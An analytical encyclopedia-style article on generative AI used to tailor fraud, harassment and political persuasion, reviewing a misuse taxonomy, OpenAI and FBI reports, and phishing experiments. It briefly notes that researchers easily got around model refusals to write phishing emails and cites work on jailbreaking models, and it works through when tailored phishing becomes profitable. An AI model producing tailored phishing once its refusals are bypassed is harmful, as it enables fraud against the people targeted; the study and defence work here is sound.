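# Targeting and personalisation as a misuse of generative AI

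## What the tactic is and how it differs from others

Targeting and personalisation is the misuse of generative AI, the family of models that produce text, images, audio or video from instructions, to tailor content to particular people or groups in order to defraud, harass or influence them. Examples include a phishing email that mentions the recipient's employer and an automated campaign call that turns to whatever issue the voter cares about. Fraudsters and campaigners tailored their messages long before generative AI, but a person had to write each version. A large language model (LLM), a generative model that produces text and can hold a conversation, writes one in seconds. This has raised worries that such quick tailoring makes fraud and political persuasion more effective. Experiments support the worry about fraud considerably more than the worry about politics.

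Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, named the tactic and placed it in a taxonomy. The six authors worked at Google, in its AI laboratory (Google DeepMind), its unit that studies misinformation and other online threats (Jigsaw) and its philanthropic arm (Google.org). They started from the academic literature, then sorted 191 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024, revising their categories as they went. By misuse they mean an attack on a generative AI tool, or the deliberate use of one in a way that may cause harm, whether or not the user intends harm. The definition excludes accidents, as well as model errors, such as invented facts or biased output, when no identifiable person is behind the harm.

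Ten of the tactics exploit what a model can do. Five of these create realistic depictions of people, and three produce fake or copied things such as documents, artworks and brands. The last two, "Scaling and Amplification" and "Targeting and Personalisation", concern what someone does with the output. The other tactics in the taxonomy are attacks on the model itself, such as jailbreaking (getting round its safety restrictions) or corrupting its training data. The paper's text gives eight such attacks, but its tables list nine. Targeting requires no such attack, and a fraudster's request may look much like an honest marketer's.

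Marchal and colleagues also separate tactics from goals and strategies. A tactic is what someone does with the model, a goal is why they do it, and a strategy is a recurring combination of the two. Suppose a criminal has an LLM write thousands of emails, each asking an employee to pay an invoice from a supplier their company really uses. The goal is fraud. The tactics are Targeting and Personalisation, because each email fits its recipient, and Scaling and Amplification, because there are thousands of them. Marchal and colleagues call this strategy a phishing scam. They allow several tactics per case but record only the goal they judged to be primary.

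### A narrow wording and a wide one

The paper defines the tactic twice. Its table of tactics defines it as "Refine outputs to target individuals with tailored attacks", and the example is a news report that WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, can write effective phishing emails. The body of the paper describes the tactic as refining a model's outputs and directing them at specific audiences, and the example is translation into different languages for different regions.

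The definition in the body is much wider than the table's, which requires an attack on an individual. In the body's version, the audience can be a whole country and the content can be anything. A firm that uses a model to translate its spare-parts catalogue into Portuguese meets this definition. The taxonomy excludes the catalogue only because its general definition of misuse requires that harm be possible, so that requirement alone separates wrongdoing from ordinary business. Iyer (2024), in *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data*, restated the tactic as aiming fake content at specific audiences, which would leave out a threatening message built entirely from true facts about its victim.

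### Targeting, personalisation and their relatives

The tactic's name covers two operations, either of which can be done without the other. Targeting means choosing which people or groups receive a message. Personalisation means changing the message to fit its recipient.

| Practice | What the sender varies | The library's notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic message | Nothing | Every household reads: "The library will open on Sundays from March." |
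| Targeting | The recipients | The same sentence goes only to households with school-age children. |
| Group segmentation | The text, group by group | Parents read about a Sunday story hour, students about quiet desks, and Polish speakers get a Polish version. |
| Personalisation | The text, person by person | Mrs Hale reads that the library will open on Sundays and that the gardening books she likes have moved to the ground floor. |
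| Microtargeting | A political message, according to data about voters | The town is voting on whether to fund Sunday opening. The campaign knows that Mrs Hale votes in local elections and has a grandson at school, so she reads about homework help. Her neighbour reads about the cost. |
| In-conversation adaptation | Each reply, according to what the person has just said | Mrs Hale asks the library's chatbot about Sundays and mentions a bad knee. The chatbot adds that the lift will be running. |

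Researchers draw these lines in different places. In public health, Niederdeppe, Boyd and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies for Effective Public Health Communication in a Complex Information Environment*, use "targeting" for writing messages to suit a subgroup and "tailoring" for writing them to suit an individual, so their targeting includes changing the content. Translation counts as targeting in this sense, because a notice in Polish suits all Polish speakers equally well. The plan for a cervical cancer screening trial, *ACCISS study rationale and design*, lists language, alongside ethnicity, as a typical trait by which communicators define a group to target. Marchal and colleagues' own example of the tactic is therefore group segmentation, which is very different from the tailored attack on an individual in their table.

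"Personalised" is an even looser word. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) define personalisation as changing content, tone and word choice to match the characteristics of the intended recipient. In their experiments on charity appeals, however, they sorted participants into 24 clusters by age (three bands), gender (two), political leaning (two) and whether they were religious. Both the human writers and the model wrote for a cluster, so a young, religious, left-leaning woman read the same post as every other woman in the sample who fit that description. This is fairly fine segmentation, and findings about it may not apply to messages that draw on one person's history.

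It is also unclear how narrow targeting must be to count as microtargeting. MIT Sloan, describing a study by Ben Tappin and colleagues, uses the word only for political ads matched to several attributes at once, such as ideology, age and moral values, and contrasts it with targeting on a single attribute. A library campaign that sorted voters by age alone would not be microtargeting in that sense.

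In-conversation adaptation draws on what a person says during the exchange rather than on information collected beforehand. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared the two in an experiment reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Some participants read a single message that GPT-4, an LLM made by OpenAI, had written from answers they gave at the start of a survey, while others exchanged six turns with the model. A sender can also combine the two. One of the methods in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) was to give a chatbot each participant's prior attitude, and their explanation of it, before the conversation began. In American campaigns that use AI for text messages, a human usually writes and sends the opening text and the AI takes over once the voter replies, according to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political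 text messages using AI*.

A chatbot can adapt during a conversation to more than what the person chooses to say. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out that a profile is typically fixed before a conversation, whereas bodily signals can track changes within a person during it. They passed heart rate and pupil size from a virtual-reality headset to a chatbot that argued against the wearer's opinions. For the first two of four conversations, participants did not know that the chatbot could receive these signals.

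### Neighbouring tactics

Three other tactics in the taxonomy often appear alongside targeting and personalisation. Scaling and Amplification concerns quantity, meaning many copies of something or the automation of work. Impersonation and Sockpuppeting concern the apparent sender, who is a real person in Impersonation and an invented one in Sockpuppeting. Ten thousand identical library notices posted by a bot would be scaling. A call in the head librarian's cloned voice, made without her knowledge, would be impersonation, and a glowing comment from a made-up local mother would be sockpuppeting. None of these messages is tailored to its recipient. But a sender can choose the quantity, the apparent author and the degree of tailoring independently, so one operation may combine all four tactics.

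In the appendix where Marchal and colleagues match strategies to tactics, Targeting and Personalisation always appears with another tactic. They pair it with Scaling and Amplification for phishing at scale. Their example is business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses by email as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. The pairing makes sense because a fraudster without a model has to choose between sending many identical emails and a few tailored ones. They use the same pair for coding help with cyberattacks, including the development of targeted malware (malicious software). Here the model fits code to a computer system, and "personalisation" doesn't describe this well. The only other pairing is with Sockpuppeting, for automated callers that hold personalised conversations with voters on a candidate's behalf.

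### Cases the coding handles badly

The same appendix includes robocalls that reach voters in their own language, but codes them only as Appropriated Likeness, the use or alteration of a real person's features. Yet the paper uses translation as its example of Targeting and Personalisation, and elsewhere describes such calls as "hypertargeted political outreach".

The entry is apparently based on the case of Eric Adams, then mayor of New York. Izaguirre (2023) reported in *Eric Adams’ revelation that he uses AI to speak in Mandarin* that Adams had sent out calls in an AI version of his own voice to promote city hiring events, in languages that included Mandarin and Yiddish, neither of which he speaks. "Appropriated" is an odd description of a voice that its owner supplied, but the code may have a rationale. Translating a notice about jobs deceives nobody, but the voice led people to believe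 that the mayor spoke Mandarin, and some stopped him in the street to say so. If the coding was based only on this deceptive element, it is sound, but the paper states no such rule.

Another entry, in which criminals clone the voice of a loved one in distress to get money from the family, is coded only as Impersonation. Yet it fits the table's definition of a tailored attack almost word for word, because the recording works only on the few people who know that voice, and the criminal has to know whom to ring. Perhaps the targeting was left uncoded because it seemed obvious, but it is just as obvious in business email compromise, where it was coded.

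The paper codes romance scams, in which a fraudster courts a victim under an invented identity and then asks for money, as Sockpuppeting and Scaling, even though the fraudster adapts to the victim throughout a long courtship by chat. The campaign caller also talks to people under an invented identity, but the paper does code it as Targeting and Personalisation. Prior data may explain the difference. The company Civox built the caller, Ashley, which phoned thousands of Pennsylvania voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress. *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI-powered political campaign caller* (Tong and Coster, 2023) reported that the system analysed voters' profiles to steer each call towards their key issues. A rule that required data gathered beforehand would include Ashley and exclude most romance scams. It would probably also include the cloned relative, which the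 paper leaves out of the tactic. A coder who used the wide wording could reasonably add the tactic to all three entries, so the small number of recorded cases depends partly on how strict the coding was.

### Whether lawful outreach is misuse

Marchal and colleagues write that some newer uses of generative AI, including personalised political communication, are "neither overtly malicious" nor in clear breach of the tools' policies. Their definition of misuse still covers such uses because it depends on possible harm, not on illegality or breach of contract. They list opinion manipulation, along with profit and reach, among the goals that are not inherently adversarial.

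One can object that this makes the word "misuse" too broad to be useful. Campaigns are supposed to talk to voters about what matters to them, in a language they understand. Adams defended the calls on that ground, and Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist quoted by WNYC, cited "more personalized" campaigns as a selling point of the technology. Daniels, an underdog who had lost to the incumbent by less than ten points, could use Ashley to hold many more conversations, in over 20 languages. Tong and Coster found no rule that directly applied to the calls at the time. If all this counts as misuse, the word covers both a call about a hiring event and the theft of $25 million through a faked video meeting, another case in the dataset, and it gives a platform or a legislator little help in deciding what to stop.

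The paper argues that the problem in all of the outreach cases is deception, because the lack of appropriate disclosure about generative AI risks misleading people. Marchal and Xu (2024) emphasise the same problem in *Mapping the misuse of generative AI*, where they describe officials who suddenly speak voters' languages without saying how. This explanation fits the Adams case well. Albert Fox Cahn, who ran a New York watchdog group on surveillance technology, described Adams's calls as "deeply unethical" because of the voice, but agreed in the same statement that the city needs announcements in residents' native languages.

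This answer does not hold for Ashley. Civox gave the caller a robotic-sounding voice and had it disclose that it was an AI, although no law required either, and one voter told Tong and Coster that he liked the call for this honesty. Marchal and colleagues cite Tong and Coster's article, so their claim about all of the cases is wrong for one of their own examples. Civox's chief executive expected competitors to build callers that sound human and do not identify themselves, but that is a reason to worry about the competitors. The use of voter profiles is a better reason for concern about Ashley, and it does not depend on whether the voice is synthetic.

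European law comes closer to addressing that concern. The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 sets rules for using personal data to target online political ads, but does not regulate the ads' content. It exempts official information that is not designed to influence a vote, which would presumably include a European mayor's notices about hiring events. The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission, and requires political ads to carry a label that states, among other things, when the sender has used targeting techniques. This is different from disclosing the use of AI, since a caller like Ashley can say it is an AI without mentioning the profile it is using.

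## How often the tactic has been recorded

Few recorded cases of generative AI misuse involve tailoring. Marchal and colleagues apparently found the tactic in five of their 191 cases. Among the ten tactics that exploit what a model can do, only Counterfeit, the imitation of a product or brand, was rarer. OpenAI and the FBI have published records since then, but neither counts tailored messages separately from other uses of AI.

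### The count in the taxonomy

Marchal and colleagues collected their cases with a proprietary social listening tool, which gathers posts and articles from millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They also searched by hand for articles that reputable news outlets and blogs published between 1 January 2023 and 5 March 2024. Their keywords included terms for the technology, such as "generative AI", "deepfake" and "Midjourney", and terms for misuse, such as "victim" and "fake". They then removed duplicates and reports outside their definition of misuse.

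Two authors read every report independently, noted the tactics in it and discussed disagreements until they agreed. They don't say how often they disagreed, which would be useful to know because the paper defines this tactic in two ways. They inferred each case's primary goal from the press coverage and call the result an "educated guess".

The paper has two tables of counts, one for tactics by goal and one for tactics by modality (text, image, audio or video).

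| Tactic | Entries by goal | Share of all 249 | Entries by modality | Share of all 258 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impersonation | 55 | 22.1% | 56 | 21.7% |
| Scaling and Amplification | 34 | 13.7% | 44 | 17.1% |
| Targeting and Personalisation | 5 | 2.0% | 7 | 2.7% |
| Counterfeit | 3 | 1.2% | 3 | 1.2% |

Two of the five entries by goal concern opinion manipulation, two concern scams and fraud, and one concerns cyberattacks. None concerns harassment, although harassment has 16 entries in all. Five of the seven entries by modality are for text and two are for audio.

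The tactic has more entries in the table of modalities than in the table of goals because a case has only one goal but can involve several modalities. If both tables describe the same five cases, all five used text and two also used audio. Those two were probably automated campaign calls, since these are the only spoken use of the tactic among the paper's strategies. The overall totals also differ because the table of modalities omits attacks on models, which make up 30 of the 249 entries by goal.

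Both totals are numbers of entries, not cases. Marchal and colleagues write that Scaling and Amplification accounted for 13% of reported cases, but its 34 entries are 13.7% of the 249 entries and 17.8% of the 191 cases, so their percentages are evidently shares of entries. Marchal and Xu write that the team's bar chart puts Impersonation at over 20%, which is consistent with its 22.1% share of entries. As a percentage of the 191 cases, Targeting and Personalisation is 2.6% and Impersonation is 28.8%. Depending on the table, the team recorded Impersonation 8 to 11 times as often as Targeting and Personalisation, and Scaling and Amplification 6 to 7 times as often.

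### Whether tailoring was really rare

The simplest explanation is that few people were using models this way. The period began only weeks after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Most of the misuse in the dataset needed very little expertise, whereas tailoring a message requires some information about the recipient. Without a model, a fraudster could also still write a tailored email, but could not easily fake a finance director's face on a video call.

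There are also good reasons to suspect an undercount. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that news outlets favour sensational incidents, and the $25 million video-meeting fraud is more newsworthy than a well-informed email about an invoice. They add that covert attacks may escape the press and that companies may keep attacks private. They would like an anonymised system for sharing such data, like one the aviation industry uses. The workshop version of their paper has the subtitle *Insights from Media Data*, which is more accurate than the "Real-World Data" of the full version.

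The coding also lowered the count. Adding one case for each of the three borderline entries (calls in voters' own languages, AI clones of relatives, and romance scams) would raise it from five to eight. Marchal and colleagues write that generative AI has helped criminals to create "more personalised and highly persuasive scams", but their tables record the tactic in only 2 of the 45 entries for scams and fraud.

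Tailoring may also be harder to notice than other tactics, although Marchal and colleagues do not test this inference. One copy of a cloned voice or a fake photograph can be enough to show that it is fake. A reporter who obtains one phishing email may see that it mentions the recipient's employer, but can't tell whether a model adapted it for that person or a criminal sent the same text to the whole company. To find out, the reporter would need other recipients' copies or the criminal's instructions to the model.

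Five cases are too few to show a trend or support a ranking. The 191 cases are not a random sample of all misuse, and even if they were, the tactic's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

### What OpenAI has seen

A company that runs a model can read the instructions users give it, which reporters cannot. OpenAI publishes case studies of operations it has banned, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains the clearest example of personalisation. Users of a small set of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, had the model draft emails offering American state officials and policy analysts in business and finance paid consulting work on behalf of a firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting. They told the model to cite each recipient's public-sector background as proof that the recipient suited the role. For one American in Shanghai, they uploaded screenshots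 of the person's LinkedIn profile and had the model draw on it.

OpenAI thought these instructions resembled the way a foreign intelligence service recruits people. It found no evidence that anyone had replied, and could not establish whether the users had sent the emails. A dataset of press reports would almost certainly have missed this case if OpenAI had not published it.

Other operations in the same report tailored their approach to a group. One was a pig-butchering scam, in which a criminal wins a victim's trust over time before taking their money. It often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine by replying to their social media posts about golf. Another network, probably in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men, using keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist then asked each man to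 choose a type of woman and relationship. Later the scammers tailored their demands too. They had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave every target a "kill" value, the scammers' estimate of how much they could take from him in a final payment. Their messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

Here the advertising keywords determined who saw the scam, which required no generative model. OpenAI judged that a scam's success depends a good deal on whether its distribution is scattershot or targeted, however much AI the scammers use.

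These case studies show that criminals use the tactic, but not how often. Each case is an operation, which may be a handful of accounts or a network with hundreds of staff, and OpenAI does not count operations by tactic. The company also sees only what people do with its own models, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that it was increasingly finding groups that appeared to use several models. The closest OpenAI has come to giving a frequency is its claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that comparison, which covers all scams, tailored or generic.

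### Influence operations and their audiences

Many of OpenAI's case studies concern covert influence operations, campaigns that try to shape opinion while hiding who runs them. OpenAI also estimates the impact of these operations, using the Breakout Scale from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The scale runs from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest). *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, OpenAI's first such report, appeared in May 2024 and covered five operations. None scored above 2, the score for an operation that is active on several platforms but has not broken out into authentic communities. OpenAI found no meaningful increase in the operations' audience from the use of its services. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, said in a remark carried by the radio station WFDD that the operations still faced the old problem of "how to get people to fall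 for it". Some of the little genuine engagement came from users who called the posts fake.

By February 2026, OpenAI had rated two operations at the low end of category 4, meaning they had broken out into mainstream media. One defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The other, probably Russian, praised Russia and criticised Western countries on Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets.

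Both operations got their higher ratings by placing articles on real news sites, so the ratings don't show that AI had made such campaigns more persuasive. In the African case, most of the articles appeared under the name of an academic who apparently does not exist. Both operations did badly on social media. The Argentinian pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post drew fewer than ten reactions. The most popular African page had about 3,000 followers, and three new ones had almost none.

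A third operation, linked to the Russian network Rybar, offers a better comparison because it produced posts in batches. Some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting accounts probably mattered more than the use of AI.

The Argentinian and African operations tailored their content only to countries. The first wrote in Argentinian Spanish, and the second covered local matters such as court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya. This is group segmentation, and OpenAI describes no messages in either operation that used data about an individual reader. The operations' poor results are therefore weak evidence about whether personalised propaganda would work.

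OpenAI's more recent cases also seem to involve broad audiences. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts, probably in China, that produced social media posts against building data centres in the United States and also targeted Chinese people overseas. Another group wrote short comments and drew political cartoons about American technology policy, according to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026).

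In August 2026, OpenAI banned a pro-Russia operation built around a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that it used the names of real researchers. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, described the method as a familiar one, in which operators build something that looks credible, fill it with content and use social media to send people there.

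### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counts complaints from the public, so its figures come from people who believe they are victims. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of about $893 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses in 2025. The FBI did not label complaints as AI-related in 2023 or 2024, so the figures can't show growth.

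The label means only that a complaint mentions AI. It can therefore include cases in which the criminal used no AI, such as a fake investment in an AI company, and it misses victims who never suspected that AI was involved. It also does not distinguish a tailored email from a cloned voice or a generic advert with a fake celebrity.

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million (71%) of the AI-related losses. The FBI notes that scammers can use AI to generate thousands of conversations that "appear different to each prospective victim". This is close to personalisation, but messages can differ without being tailored to their recipients. The FBI does not say how many complaints involved such conversations.

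It also argues that because total losses to investment fraud exceeded $8 billion, many victims must not realise how far AI was involved. The gap alone can't establish that, since some of the other scammers may not have used AI.

Few complaints are labelled AI-related in the types of fraud where one would most expect tailored text. The label applies to 135 of 24,768 complaints about business email compromise (0.5%) and 803 of 191,561 about phishing and spoofing (0.4%), compared with 6.0% for investment fraud. The low numbers could mean that criminals seldom use models to write these emails, but they would also be low if such use were common, because victims can rarely tell that a model wrote an email.

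The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put the cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 much higher, at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This estimate includes losses that victims never reported. It is about 7.1 times the FBI's figure for AI, and the group's total for all online crime, $148.2 billion, is also about 7.1 times the losses in the FBI's data. The group therefore seems to have multiplied both FBI figures by the same factor, which assumes that victims of AI-related fraud are as likely to report it as victims of other online crime.

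## Tailored fraud and harassment of individuals

The worry about tailored fraud is mainly an argument about cost:

1. A deceptive message succeeds more often if its author has tailored it to the recipient.
2. Tailoring used to take skilled labour, so criminals reserved it for a few valuable targets.
3. LLMs remove most of that labour.
4. Tailored fraud can therefore spread from those few targets to everyone.

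Whether tailoring pays depends on a simple condition:

(p_t − p_g) × V > c

Here p_t is the success rate of a tailored message, p_g is the success rate of a generic one, V is what a success is worth to the fraudster, and c is the extra cost of tailoring one message. Suppose 3 in 100 people fall for a tailored email and 1 in 100 for a generic one, and each victim is worth $50. Tailoring then brings in an extra dollar per email, which is less than ten minutes of a skilled writer's time would cost but far more than the few cents it would cost to use a model.

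### A field experiment at a German university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports the largest test of spear phishing by LLM, in which a deceptive message is written for a specific recipient. The researchers sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig as part of the university's security training. Searches for the employees' email addresses turned up public information about 4,010 of them. For most of this group, small open models condensed the information into a profile and wrote an email to suit it, typically about a conference, a collaboration or another university matter.

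| Email | Writer | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tailored | Model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored | Security researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic | Model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic | Person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0% because they divide by emails sent, but they divide by emails delivered for their other rates. They conclude that tailoring by a model nearly tripled the click rate. They seem to have included the researcher's emails as well when calculating the exact ratio, 2.74.

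The comparison also overstates the effect of tailoring. Most of the generic emails went to employees without public information, who clicked on only 3.6% of them. The researchers also sent generic emails to a random 600 of the people with public information. Of the 547 that arrived, 32 (5.9%) got a click. On this fairer comparison, tailoring by a model raised the click rate by 4.5 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.8. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 7 points.

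Even this gain may not be due to tailoring alone, because the emails also differed in topic. One generic email was a password notice much like those in the university's earlier trainings, and the other invited recipients to take a survey. A generic conference invitation might have done better than either.

Longer profiles did not make tailored emails more effective. Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into thirds by profile length. Tailored emails got clicks from 12.7% of the third with the shortest profiles, 12.1% of the middle third and 6.3% of the third with the longest. Generic emails to the same thirds got 5.5%, 6.6% and 5.5%, so tailoring added less than one percentage point for people with the longest profiles. The researchers suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles until the concrete details disappeared. However, they found that the emails reused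 nearly the same share of words from long profiles (about 17%) as from shorter ones (18%). Alternatively, people with long profiles may get so many invitations, real and fake, that they have learned to ignore them.

The employees did not consent to the experiment and could not withdraw. The training was mandatory, and the staff council required anonymous click data, so the researchers could not remove one person's results. The data protection officers of both institutions approved the study. The researchers read every email before it went out, removed four, and kept their code private. They also had to warn staff about the training a week before the first emails, which probably lowered all the click rates.

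### What the numbers imply about cost

Processing all 4,010 people cost about $120, or three cents each. The security researcher spent seven minutes on each email. To put a price on that time, and on a click, one can use estimates from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They take average hourly wages of $34.55 in the United States and $5.47 in Russia. With the fairer generic rate of 5.9%, the condition gives these thresholds:

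| Writer of the tailored email | Extra clicks per 100 emails | Cost per email | Tailoring pays if a click is worth more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 4.5 | $0.03 | $0.66 |
| Person on the Russian wage | 18.4 | $0.64 | $3.47 |
| Person on the American wage | 18.4 | $4.03 | $22 |

Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to one, with a middle estimate of 2.35%. A click is then worth $0.82 at the low estimate, $3.20 at the middle one and $10.74 at the high one. Tailoring emails with a model is profitable at all three values, though at the lowest it earns less than a cent per email. Tailoring them by hand is never profitable at the American wage and is profitable at the Russian wage only at the highest value, so the difference between the two methods matches the prediction of the cost argument.

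The value of a click is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing email leads to a payment, so they used the rates at which clicks on legitimate marketing lead to sales.

The three-cent figure also excludes the cost of building the system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their own tool cost about $16,000 to build, and calculate that a fraudster would have to email between 2,859 and 54,123 people to break even, depending on how many clicks lead to money. This upfront cost favours large operations, or criminals who can buy a tool someone else has built.

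The researchers could not link any public information to the email addresses of nearly half of the university's employees, and universities publish more about their staff than most employers do. The experiment therefore does not show that everyone can be targeted this way. A criminal with stolen customer records could target more people, but the experiment did not test that.

### A smaller experiment with higher click rates

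Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, for an experiment. The participants, who expected targeted marketing emails, gave their affiliation and field of work. Each then received one of four kinds of phishing email.

| Email | Click rate |
| --- | --- |
| Generic scam email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and sent by a fully automated system | 54% |
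| Automated, with human corrections | 56% |

The control email differed from the others in quality as well as tailoring, so the gap between 12% and 54% cannot be attributed to personalisation alone. The control was real spam, which the researchers toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. The other emails were better written and followed established advice on persuasion.

The experts' result is evidence against individual tailoring. Everyone in that group received the same email, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, which suited students and researchers in general. This group segmentation did as well as automated emails that drew on each person's own work. If a fraudster can write one email like that for a whole group, p_t − p_g is close to zero, and even the automated system's cost of four cents per message is wasted.

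Heiding and colleagues expect that sending everyone the same email will work less well in larger and more varied groups. Czybik and colleagues' results fit this, since their generic emails to a whole university did poorly. But Heiding and colleagues' experiment, with about 25 people per group, was too small to show that any two of its three successful methods are equally good.

Both experiments used models much weaker than those available in late 2026. Czybik and colleagues treat the security researcher's 24.2% as an upper bound for better models, but there is no obvious reason a stronger model could not beat a person who had seven minutes per email.

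### When personal details backfire

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied how adding details about the target affects how convincing a phishing email is. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for information about their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails for each, two at each of four levels of detail. The first level used only the workplace. The second added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker and a shared project. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it, which produced 1,436 valid ratings.

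People said they would open the link in 31.9% of emails at the first level and 43.0% at the fourth. The odds rose by an average of 28% per level, but the second and third levels had nearly identical rates (36.4% and 36.3%), and only the fourth was clearly different from the first.

Participants also explained why they found their highest- and lowest-rated emails convincing or unconvincing. A third of their remarks about personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong, vague or out of place. One person rejected an email about lesson plans because they never wrote any. Others said that a request like this would reach them by phone or on Microsoft Teams, and a model may not have that information even if it has their job title.

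Heiding and colleagues' automated searches found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Real fraudsters would probably make more such mistakes, because the study's participants had supplied the details themselves.

Francia and colleagues also found that, among people who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28% between the first and fourth levels, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, tailored attacks would also give security staff fewer warnings.

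### From a click to a loss

These experiments measure different things. Francia and colleagues surveyed people who knew about the deception and asked what they would do. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, found that people considered emails tailored from social media posts less suspicious than real phishing emails, but the researchers never sent the tailored emails to the people described in them. Czybik and colleagues and Heiding and colleagues counted clicks. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, report that AI-written phishing emails compromised 11% of 108 older volunteers, but this figure alone does not show how much tailoring contributed. None of these studies measured money lost, and there are several reasons why extra clicks might not lead to extra losses.

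**Filters may stop the emails.** The university's spam filter let the experimental emails through by arrangement, so the click rates don't account for filtering. But when the researchers tested the filter on their attacks, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. Heiding and colleagues had more success using an LLM, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to show that such a filter is usable, since one that wrongly flagged a tenth of all legitimate emails would still flag none of 18 about 15% of the time. Filters may even encourage attackers to tailor their emails, because thousands of identical emails are easier to recognise than thousands of different ones.

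**Account protections may make a click less valuable to an attacker.** If a login also requires a code from the owner's phone, a stolen password is worth much less. This requirement reduces V for password theft but does not protect a victim who willingly pays a fake invoice.

**Tailored fraud still needs people to collect the money.** Heiding and colleagues leave this work out of their profit estimates, which they say are probably too high as a result. In the Cambodian dating scam that OpenAI described, a chatbot opened the conversation, then human operators worked alongside further automation. "Mentors" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed each man for larger and larger payments. A gang whose staff are already busy gains little from more replies, unless tailoring brings it richer victims. The need for staff seriously limits the spread of tailored fraud, but this limit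 will weaken if models take over more of the later conversation.

Crude scams already work, which the condition accounts for through p_g. The experts' shared email shows that individual tailoring may add little to a good generic message. But a small gain can be enough, because at three cents per email, one extra payment of $136 covers the cost of tailoring about 4,500 emails.

### Defences

Czybik and colleagues focus mainly on limiting the damage after a click, because some people will always click. They recommend a second login step for all important services, accounts that can reach only what their owners need, and networks divided so that an intruder can't move freely. These measures work however convincing the email was.

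Francia and colleagues also recommend training people to recognise personalised phishing, though they acknowledge that studies disagree about whether phishing training works. Their generic emails got slightly fewer clicks (about 4%) than the university's training emails in 2024 (5.3% and 7.0%), perhaps because staff had learned to spot familiar templates, but their tailored emails got more. The researchers suggest teaching people that a fraudulent message can contain correct personal details, and that they should check a request through a website or phone number they already know. They also want reporting to be quick and easy.

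Some researchers also recommend publishing less personal information. Czybik and colleagues concede that universities and public bodies can't remove names and roles, but advise cutting unnecessary details. Their results give this only weak support, since the people with the longest profiles clicked least. Heiding and colleagues would first remove details that are useful to an attacker but not to the person they describe.

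Refusals by the models offer limited protection. Heiding and colleagues easily got around them, and noted that a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

### Harassment of named people

The cost argument applies poorly to harassment. A harasser may want to hurt only one person and often already knows a lot about them, so success rates over thousands of emails hardly matter. The message may also be about the victim but sent to other people.

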